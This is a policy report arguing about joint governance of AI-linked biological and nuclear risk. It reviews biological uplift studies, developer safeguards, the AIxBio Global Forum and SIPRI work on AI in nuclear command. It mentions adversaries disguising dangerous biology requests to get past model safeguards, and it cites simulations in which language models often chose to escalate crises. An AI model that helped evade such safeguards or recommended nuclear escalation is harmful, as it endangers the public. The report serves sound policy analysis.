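# AI's Links to Biological and Nuclear Risk as an Argument for Joint Governance

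## Why AI is said to link biological and nuclear risk

For decades governments have dealt with biological and nuclear weapons through separate treaties, agencies and experts. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now supply some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and states are beginning to use it in the systems that detect nuclear attacks and command their own nuclear weapons. Some specialists in arms control and AI policy conclude that the two risks call for joint governance, meaning any arrangement that handles both together, from a common forum of experts to a single treaty. Others would keep governing them separately because they differ so much in the people involved, the materials and the means of control.

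The case for joint governance has a simple form:

1. AI is changing both biological risk and nuclear risk.
2. The institutions that deal with these risks treat them apart.
3. Therefore governments and AI developers should govern the two risks together.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the first two steps. The federation, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, drew on workshops with more than 300 participants. *Converging Risks* divides risk into threat (who might do harm, and with what ability), vulnerability (the weak points that let the harm through) and consequence (how bad the result is). It argues that AI can affect all three at once, in several fields, by giving attackers more ability, adding software that its operators do not fully understand, and shortening the time available to catch mistakes. The older institutions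 developed around dangers with clearer physical boundaries, and states wrote a separate treaty for each. *AI & Tech*, an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risk, similarly complains that governments built their frameworks for both around fewer actors and slower change.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. One technology can change two risks without linking them, just as computers changed both banking and surgery without creating a reason to merge bank supervision with hospital inspection. The argument also needs the premise that AI creates some link between biological and nuclear risk that separate institutions would miss or handle badly. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) come close to supplying this premise in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.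 They grant that AI affects the two threats differently, and find the link in the problems of governing them: AI companies may be the first to notice a dangerous new capability, but judging what it means takes weapons experts. This is one of several kinds of link, and people who endorse joint governance may have different ones in mind.

### Three kinds of link

A *common cause* is a link in which AI raises two risks without either affecting the other. Suppose a language model helps an amateur solve a laboratory problem, and an air force installs machine-learning software that mistakes a harmless rocket launch for an attack. AI has raised both biological and nuclear risk, but the warning software would be no safer if the amateur gave up.

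An *interaction effect* occurs when a change in one risk changes the other. The usual illustration is a biological attack that sets off a nuclear crisis. An epidemic breaks out in a nuclear-armed state during a confrontation with a rival, and the government, unable to tell whether the outbreak is natural, comes to suspect the rival. If AI makes such attacks more likely, it also makes nuclear war of this kind more likely, even if no nuclear command system contains any AI. Parts of this scenario have some support. The Federation of American Scientists warns that health authorities may struggle to tell natural outbreaks from engineered ones. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Wan, who directs research on these weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that some nuclear-armed states would now consider using nuclear weapons in a wider range of circumstances,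 including in response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks". But he does not mention biological attack. His examples are a cyber operation against a satellite network on the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian strategic bombers in 2025. The federation's list of ways a conflict might spread between domains covers conventional, cyber, nuclear and information operations, but not biology. For now, the interaction between biological and nuclear risk is mostly a plausible scenario.

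A *shared control point* is a place where one measure can reduce both risks, even if the risks are otherwise unrelated. The obvious candidate is the release of an AI model. Before releasing a model, a company can use one round of tests to check whether the model gives dangerous help with pathogens or with nuclear or radiological material. If it does, the company can hold the model back or restrict who uses it. AI developers already group these dangers. According to TIME, the commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks together. Developers' safety rules and some laws often abbreviate the first four as CBRN.

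Each kind of link would justify a different response. A common cause is a reason to watch AI's progress closely and tell both sets of specialists about it. An interaction effect is a reason for officials who investigate outbreaks to communicate with those who manage nuclear crises. A shared control point is a reason for a common rule at that point, which might not cover any other part of either risk.

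### The term "AI convergence"

"Convergence" is the word most often used in place of the missing premise. Its broad sense comes from *AI Convergence*, an undated page by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies are dual-use, meaning that they serve both peaceful and harmful ends. AI is also dual-use, and the institute uses "AI convergence" to mean AI's power to amplify the dual-use character of the others. The institute may not have coined the phrase, since the page describes it as already in use. According to the page, policy experts have usually studied each technology in isolation and assumed that the threats interact little. The institute wants a typology of convergence risks under two headings, "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment", but the page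 defines neither.

Narrower uses of "convergence" are at least as old. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched a report on the convergence of AI and the life sciences alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, discussed those weapons "in convergence with AI", and another of the institute's briefs concerns the convergence of AI with nuclear command. Each of these joins AI to one field. The broad claim is that AI changes biological, nuclear and other risks at the same time and so links them to one another. The second part of that claim needs more evidence than the first. When the Federation of American Scientists presented its report, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, called AI a force multiplier that reshapes nuclear, biological,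 cyber and military risk "simultaneously", in remarks the federation published. A common cause would produce simultaneous change, so such change is not evidence of an interaction effect. A shared control point would also need its own evidence.

Aguirre's institute also paid for the report. The federation states that the views in it are the authors' own, but the report, which contains the fullest statement of the premises, is not independent of the term's best-known promoter.

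### Two regimes

Nuclear control depends on the scarcity of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on this. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which undertake to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff measure and account for nuclear material to check that none has been diverted from peaceful use. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the treaty; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

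The NPT does not cap the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. Agreements between Washington and Moscow capped the two largest, but the last of these, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) of 2010, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits informally, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States did not respond. President Donald Trump instead called for a new and improved treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations in February, though the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.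 The wider nuclear diplomacy of 2026 did not take up AI either. The NPT's review conference ended without a consensus document, and negotiators removed all the language on AI from the draft, according to Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has no such material to control. Its ban depends largely on purpose. The same microbe, fermenter or technique is lawful in a vaccine programme and unlawful in a weapons programme. Hospitals, universities and companies worldwide hold the materials and employ people with the skills. Both have become easier to obtain, and Chaudhry and Klein point to two decades of falling costs and widening access in biotechnology, including cheaper DNA sequencing and faster DNA synthesis. Inspectors could not account for bacteria as they do for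 plutonium, because bacteria multiply. In any case, the BWC has no inspectors. States tried for years to negotiate a verification system and gave up in 2001, and Shaw and colleagues still list its absence among the chief weaknesses of arms control.

### Where AI enters

The AI relevant to biological risk comes largely in products that many people can use. Specialists call the overlap of AI and the life sciences "AIxBio". It includes general chatbots, which can explain and advise, and specialised tools that help to design biological molecules. AI agents that carry out research tasks on their own may add to both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* grants that building a virus from an AI's design is not trivial, but says the technical barriers keep falling. Laboratory skill and access to materials are still obstacles, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges.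 Shaw and colleagues think some of that protection is weakening too, because "cloud laboratories" let customers run experiments remotely. Experiments are needed to measure "uplift", researchers' term for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Herzog and colleagues cite an industry report that several leading developers have already restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to make chemical or biological weapons.

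The nuclear side involves far fewer decision-makers. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that detect an attack, support decisions and carry launch orders, and each nuclear-armed government runs its own. AI becomes part of NC3 when one of those governments chooses to use it there, for instance to sort warning data or assess what an adversary is doing. The federation's analysts fear that officers and leaders would trust a wrong output, or would have too little time to question it. They cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a satellite system that was reporting an American attack. A modern AI model is much harder to second-guess than the software Petrov dealt with.

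The most often proposed remedy for nuclear risk from AI is human control, which means that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle in 2024, but states have not agreed on what it requires in practice. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a government can do much on its own by limiting AI to low-stakes tasks that leave time for human review. Lin expects little from international limits because they would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

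Commercial models also contribute to some nuclear risk, so the contrast between many users and a few governments is not complete. Shaw and colleagues mention that technically advanced states might use AI to overcome obstacles to building a weapon, and that non-state groups might use it to find weak points in civilian nuclear plants. The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI is unlikely to enable such groups to build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term, and worries more about "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material. Testing models before release could be relevant to all of these dangers, but it would not cover software that a defence ministry develops for its own command system, because that software is not released.

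### How much "joint" might mean

Some proposals connect the two fields but would keep their regimes separate. Wan suggests that the NPT's review process set up a body to assess new technology, citing the science and technology review that BWC members have been discussing as one possible model. The Future of Life Institute's brief on nuclear command proposes declarations by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

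Exchanging information is the least demanding form of joint governance, because no government would have to give up authority over its weapons or laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists wants the United States and other governments to share test results, warning signs and patterns of incidents involving AI, through secret and open channels. The governments would also agree on common terms and on a procedure for raising the alarm quickly when AI turns up in suspicious biological design work or in nuclear decision support.

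A standing forum would go further by bringing the same people together repeatedly to seek a common view. Shaw and colleagues call this the "missing" institution. In the version Herzog and colleagues describe, AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which emerging capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The seven principles from an April 2026 conference at Asilomar, California, are a first product of this approach. Such a forum can advise and persuade but cannot compel anyone to act.

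Common rules for AI models would put duties on developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as a single systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Under such rules, a developer answers to one authority for both biological and nuclear misuse. The rules could be voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, or legally binding. Chaudhry and Klein call for minimum audits before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

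The most ambitious option is a single treaty that places obligations on states in both fields, perhaps with one body to check compliance. It would need the consent of nuclear-armed governments that have let their last bilateral limits lapse. It would also have to settle how to verify compliance in biology, a question the BWC's members gave up on. Shaw and colleagues do not call for such a treaty. They consider the NPT and the BWC indispensable and present their forum as a way to strengthen both.

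## AI-enabled biological threats: the uplift studies and the AIxBio Global Forum

The biological half of the case for joint governance assumes that AI gives would-be attackers real help. Researchers have been trying to measure that help since 2023. Their results conflict, partly because the models keep improving and partly because the studies measure different things.

### How researchers measure uplift

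An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second complete a task, the ratio of their success rates, called the risk ratio, is 2, meaning that AI doubled the chance of success. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

The task can be a planning exercise, a knowledge test or laboratory work. In a planning exercise, teams play attackers and experts grade their plans. This covers an attack from start to finish, including logistics, but it doesn't test whether the plan would work, and the results may depend more on the team's ability than on the model's. Knowledge tests cost little enough to repeat with every new model. Many involve no human participants, so they measure what the model can do, not how much it helps a person. Even when people take part, a correct answer doesn't show that they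 could carry out the experiment.

Laboratory trials with novices come closest to testing the real difficulty of biological work, because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. But such trials take months, and the models tested are old by the time the results appear. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a participant at a June 2025 roundtable complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

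A model may do badly in a test because it lacks the knowledge, because its safeguards make it refuse to answer, or because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) therefore separates tests of capability, tests of safeguards and uplift studies, and warns that none of them directly measures biological risk. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst has to specify the attacker, the path to harm and the obstacle on that path that the AI removes. Better answers to written questions may be of little use to an attacker who still lacks materials or a laboratory.

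### Two RAND studies with opposite conclusions

The best-known planning exercise tested models from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, set 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores by a geometric mean:

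viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula gives a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those from teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to use. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. Their evidence was weak, since only four teams worked without a model and differences among the teams probably mattered more than the AI did. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

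In a second RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) came to the opposite view. They argued that safety assessments create a false sense of security because they overrate the importance of tacit knowledge. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who had carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb, and to past efforts to write down how to make viruses step by step. They then questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

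The study is evidence about the information the models can provide. It had no comparison group, and the researchers could recognise a correct answer, which a beginner often cannot. Testing whether a beginner could turn such answers into results would require a laboratory study.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Earlier laboratory studies were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked at a bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The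 researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The models were the best available in mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several from OpenAI, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August, near the end of the trial. All ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

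Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with both a serious hindrance and a more than twofold benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

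Other measures from the same trial suggest that the AI models gave some uplift. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI models did worst at helping people assemble DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

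The trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. The researchers had expected beginners to fail at cell culture, since mentors usually teach it in person, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. At least in that task, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than specialists had assumed, with or without AI. However, the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

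Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised their accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On several tests, they came close to human experts or beat them. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust forecasts of laboratory success based on written tests alone.

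### The sceptics and the models of 2026

In 2024 the sceptics had a strong case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review written partly by staff of the AI developer Cohere, examined two routes to harm: language models that supply information and plans, and specialised tools that help design new biological material. The reviewers found the research on both immature and often speculative or weak in method, and they saw no immediate risk from the models and tools then available. The historical record also supports caution about claims of high risk. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering fifty years, with a median death toll of zero.

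The complaint about method is somewhat weaker now that a large randomised trial exists, though sceptics can fairly cite the trial's main result. The judgement about current models has held up much less well. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey for NTI, reports that in April 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that their newest models could give meaningful help to users with some technical background. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September applies two thresholds to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company judged that the model had reached the lower one, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, at which AI would replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic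 had already called the same judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Outside testers also see rapid improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that evaluates AI models, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this OpenAI model outperformed every earlier model on three of the group's four knowledge tests. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), examined the second of the sceptics' two routes. Specialised design tools normally require expertise that beginners lack. The researchers asked seven language models, acting as agents, to choose suitable tools and operate two of them. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but lower when they had to work this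 out from a realistic scenario. They could run the tools, but not reliably, and closed models often refused work that touched on anything risky.

The 2024 RAND exercise is therefore no guide to present models. The laboratory trial is harder to dismiss, because a controlled comparison of novices measures something different from a developer's assessment of its own model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the September assessment, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. Still, Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the developers have released several generations of models since. On the evidence of late 2026, a leading model without safeguards probably gives real help to people with some technical training. It is far less certain how much it would help a complete beginner with laboratory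 work.

### Where safeguards work and where they do not

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. The public gets Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks high-risk biological tasks, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which permits more. Deciding which tasks to block is hard because, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes, capable adversaries know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A developer can also apply such controls only to a model it runs itself. As the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out, anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it without company oversight.

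Specialised biological tools have even less protection. NTI says that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse, but gives no source. The figure probably comes from a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found safeguards of any kind on 3% of them. That survey covered only part of the field, since Lee and colleagues cite an index of more than 1,100 tools released since 2019. A count also gives harmless and dangerous tools the same weight, so the figure is good evidence that safeguards are rare but not of how much danger this creates.

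Restricting one tool may not achieve much either. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) notes that within six months AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had an open-source competitor with comparable abilities that took a quarter of the computing power to train.

Controlling the release of AI models is therefore less useful as a way to reduce both biological and nuclear risk, because a rule about protein-design software would reduce only biological risk. DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers are asking for and who they are, would also reduce only biological risk. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable considered measures like this, which apply outside the AI model, the most practical available. A bipartisan bill that would require screening in the United States reached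 the Senate in February 2026.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's forum grew out of a recommendation in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a 2023 NTI report by Carter, Wheeler and Chwalek, who interviewed more than 30 experts. The first of the report's six proposals was an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for AI models. The forum held its first meeting online in April 2024, as the International AI-Bio Forum. According to NTI, the participants included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to include countries without advanced AI because, as one of them put it, "the risks will come for free".

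The group, now called the AIxBio Global Forum, has more than 25 members. The members named in NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* come from organizations including Google DeepMind, RAND, Tianjin University, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and the funder Sentinel Bio. One of its working groups deals with biological design tools, and another with forecasting, risk assessment and evaluation.

In 2025 the forum issued a statement on biosecurity risks, whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. It warns that AI could let more people cause harm, make the worst attacks more severe and weaken defences such as disease surveillance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative text says that AI-assisted design of pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could be feasible within a few years if safeguards do not keep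 up. It calls in general terms for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on rules and technical protections.

NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, published with the statement, makes more specific requests. It calls on governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, and on life-science funders to consider biosecurity when awarding money. It also calls on governments to spread good practice, as it emerges, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. None of these requests is addressed directly to AI developers, whom they would affect mainly through grant conditions or law.

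The forum's newest project concerns developers more directly. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, set up a working group for people who test models for biological capabilities in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to NTI, developers already use such tests to decide whether to restrict a model, but two teams can report different results for the same model because they tested it differently. Choosing "high" or "max" reasoning effort can change a score, and evaluators do not always report which they used. The group plans a common reporting template and an exercise in which members decide how they would respond to the same finding. The exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

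The group has no power over anyone and will not certify models, audit companies or decide on releases. Its members may discuss only public information. This rule excludes some of the most important results, but without it Chinese and Western evaluators might not be able to meet. In the winter scan, Teran reports growing concern that export controls could apply to model evaluations.

For the first of the two horizon scans, which forecast developments in the field, Teran consulted 21 experts in late 2025. They disagreed about whether AI companies would keep up safeguards that no law requires. By the second scan, in spring 2026, Teran found the uplift studies "mixed", and several experts wanted to move beyond evaluation as the main tool of governance. They complained that nobody had settled how much risk is tolerable, so governments and companies could not tell from a test result what to do.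 The forum can help evaluators agree on what a score means, but someone with authority still has to decide which score should stop a release.

For now, the forum relies mostly on persuading governments. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced a lunchtime event in Geneva, alongside a meeting on strengthening the BWC, to present the statement to the treaty's members. The BWC has no verification system for enforcing such recommendations, but it brings together the officials responsible for biological weapons policy.

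The forum connects AI to biology through developers, funders and the BWC, but it leaves out nuclear weapons, even though NTI works on both. This choice makes sense because the two fields need different participants. DNA manufacturers and funders of life-science research have no role in nuclear command, and the officers who run warning systems have nothing to contribute to a standard for testing biological tools. Another reason, offered by participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, is that AI both spreads biological skills to more people and extends what experts can do, so the uniform approach traditionally used for weapons of mass destruction fits poorly. Developers of general-purpose models are the main exception to this separation, because they test the same products for biological and nuclear misuse and could use much of the same reporting template for both.

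## AI in nuclear command: SIPRI's analysis and the Biden–Xi statement

No one outside a nuclear-armed government can learn for certain what software its command system runs, or test that system the way biosecurity researchers can test how many novices succeed in a laboratory. Outsiders have to rely on official statements, news of military contracts, a few past accidents and research on how people use machines under pressure. SIPRI researchers brought much of this material together in four papers between September 2024 and October 2025.

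### What nuclear forces use now

Nuclear command systems have used simple AI since the Cold War. Chernavskikh (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes rule-based AI, for which programmers write out every rule, from machine learning, in which a system finds statistical patterns in data. Early-warning systems use rule-based programs to recognise a missile launch, calculate the missile's path and pass the result to human operators, who check it. Similar programs help to transmit launch orders and aim missiles. These rule-based programs are predictable, but they cope badly with situations their programmers did not foresee.

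Machine learning is much less established. Chernavskikh found that all nine nuclear-armed states were interested in its military uses. Several were trying it on narrow tasks such as sorting satellite images or sonar recordings, but he saw no fully operational advanced system. A year later, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, still believed that no autonomous nuclear weapon was in service. The nearest candidate is Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, which President Vladimir Putin said in early 2024 was close to finishing its tests. These judgements rest on public sources about secretive programmes, and AI has improved much since, so they may understate what is in use today.

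Chernavskikh also lists reasons for governments to hold back, including unreliable output, exposure to cyberattack and old military computers that are hard to adapt. Better models may remove some of these obstacles, but they will not remove the shortage of data, because there have been few nuclear crises and governments are deliberately vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons.

Some military AI starts as a civilian product. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Chinese army turned a language model that Meta had released publicly into a tool for intelligence analysis. Releasing a model can therefore affect armed forces as well as amateurs. But developers' pre-release tests would not flag this use, because summarising intelligence reports is an ordinary skill.

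### How AI could make nuclear use more likely

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and making it more sensitive reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Machine learning adds to the problem because operators often cannot trace why a model classified a signal as a missile, and an enemy could corrupt its training data. But Su and colleagues note that AI could also give leaders more time to respond if it recognises an attack sooner.

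The damage a false alarm can do depends on how fast a state plans to react. Russia and the United States, unlike France, keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads land. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any response. However, American officials think China may be moving towards launch on warning.

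AI can also help interpret the sensor data. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, divide such decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that recommend a response. Even a system that only describes a situation can influence a decision. If it labels an adversary's troop movements "attack preparations", an officer may accept that conclusion along with the facts.

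Time pressure makes it even harder to question an AI system's output. Suppose a system rates an incoming missile as probably nuclear, and a commander has a few minutes to respond. To challenge the rating, she would have to find out which data it depends on and check it against another source. Even an officer who fully understands the system may not manage this in time. She is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Chernavskikh and Palayer think this is a bigger danger than removing people from the process. People would still be involved, but without the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

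The same researchers argue that AI predicts physical events better than intentions. Physics determines where a missile will land, but not whether a government is bluffing. They were writing in mid-2025, and newer models may be better at reading intentions, but this would be hard to confirm because there are so few past crises to test them on.

Experiments with language models give these worries some support. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had language models make decisions for countries in fictional crises, and the models often chose to escalate. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that the training data may have been biased, or that the models lacked the moral restraint that makes people treat nuclear use as taboo, but add that the models are too opaque for anyone to tell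 why they escalated.

The experiment is weak evidence about real command systems. Its models acted as governments, whereas the systems that worry SIPRI would advise officers, who can refuse. Nothing was at stake, and the models were several generations older than those of late 2026. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a model will sometimes recommend escalation, but it does not show how often a commander would agree.

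AI can raise nuclear risk even if it isn't used in any nuclear system. Deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. AI that searches satellite images for mobile launchers, or sonar recordings for submarines, could help an enemy find the weapons meant for retaliation, which accurate conventional missiles or drones could then destroy. Even if the enemy couldn't carry out such an attack, a government that fears one may build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or, in a crisis, use them before it loses them.

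Some planners already reason this way. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued for road-mobile missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. Chernavskikh and Palayer, however, expect large and varied arsenals to survive an attack of this kind in the near term. They worry more about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

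The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows how these pressures can combine. India fired supersonic BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

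American doctrine may also link nuclear use to biological attack. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which Su and colleagues take to include biological ones. Their reading gives some support to the interaction effect, but it concerns one government's 2018 policy, which would apply whether or not the attackers had used AI.

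### Is AI a minor cause?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that AI adds little to the danger of nuclear war. People chose to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, to let a single leader order a nuclear strike (as in the United States, Russia and France), and to build American warning satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional defence. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from a system without modern machine learning. In Rawalpindi, the warning was short because the missile was fast and the two countries are neighbours, and different guidance software would not have changed that. On this view, governments would do more good by taking missiles off high alert than by regulating algorithms.

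The reply is that AI makes these older dangers worse. A commander who has only 30 seconds to decide has more reason to rely on a machine, and governments that expect such short deadlines have more reason to buy one. Su and colleagues see this incentive for Pakistan after the BrahMos strikes. Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new risks or only aggravates old ones, but they leave the question open.

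The sceptic is probably right about the present balance of risk, since alert postures already exist and much advanced AI is still experimental. But this is no reason to ignore AI. The sceptic's remedy, giving leaders more time, would also make it easier to catch a machine's mistakes.

### The meanings of human control

Governments have responded to these dangers mainly by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Su, Chernavskikh and Wan find this too narrow because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not most of what leads up to it. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen would still satisfy the promise. The promise also does not cover conventional weapons that threaten another state's nuclear forces.

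Governments also do not agree on what "human control" means. Strictly, a human "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. "Human control" may mean either or something else. US policy from 2022 requires a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional weapons. Russia objects to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" in autonomous weapons generally, although the commander of its missile forces has said that replacing people in nuclear decisions is impractical for now.

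Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. Their officials fear that insisting on human control makes it sound acceptable for a human to start a nuclear war. The United States included the principle in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it before opening the declaration to other countries that November.

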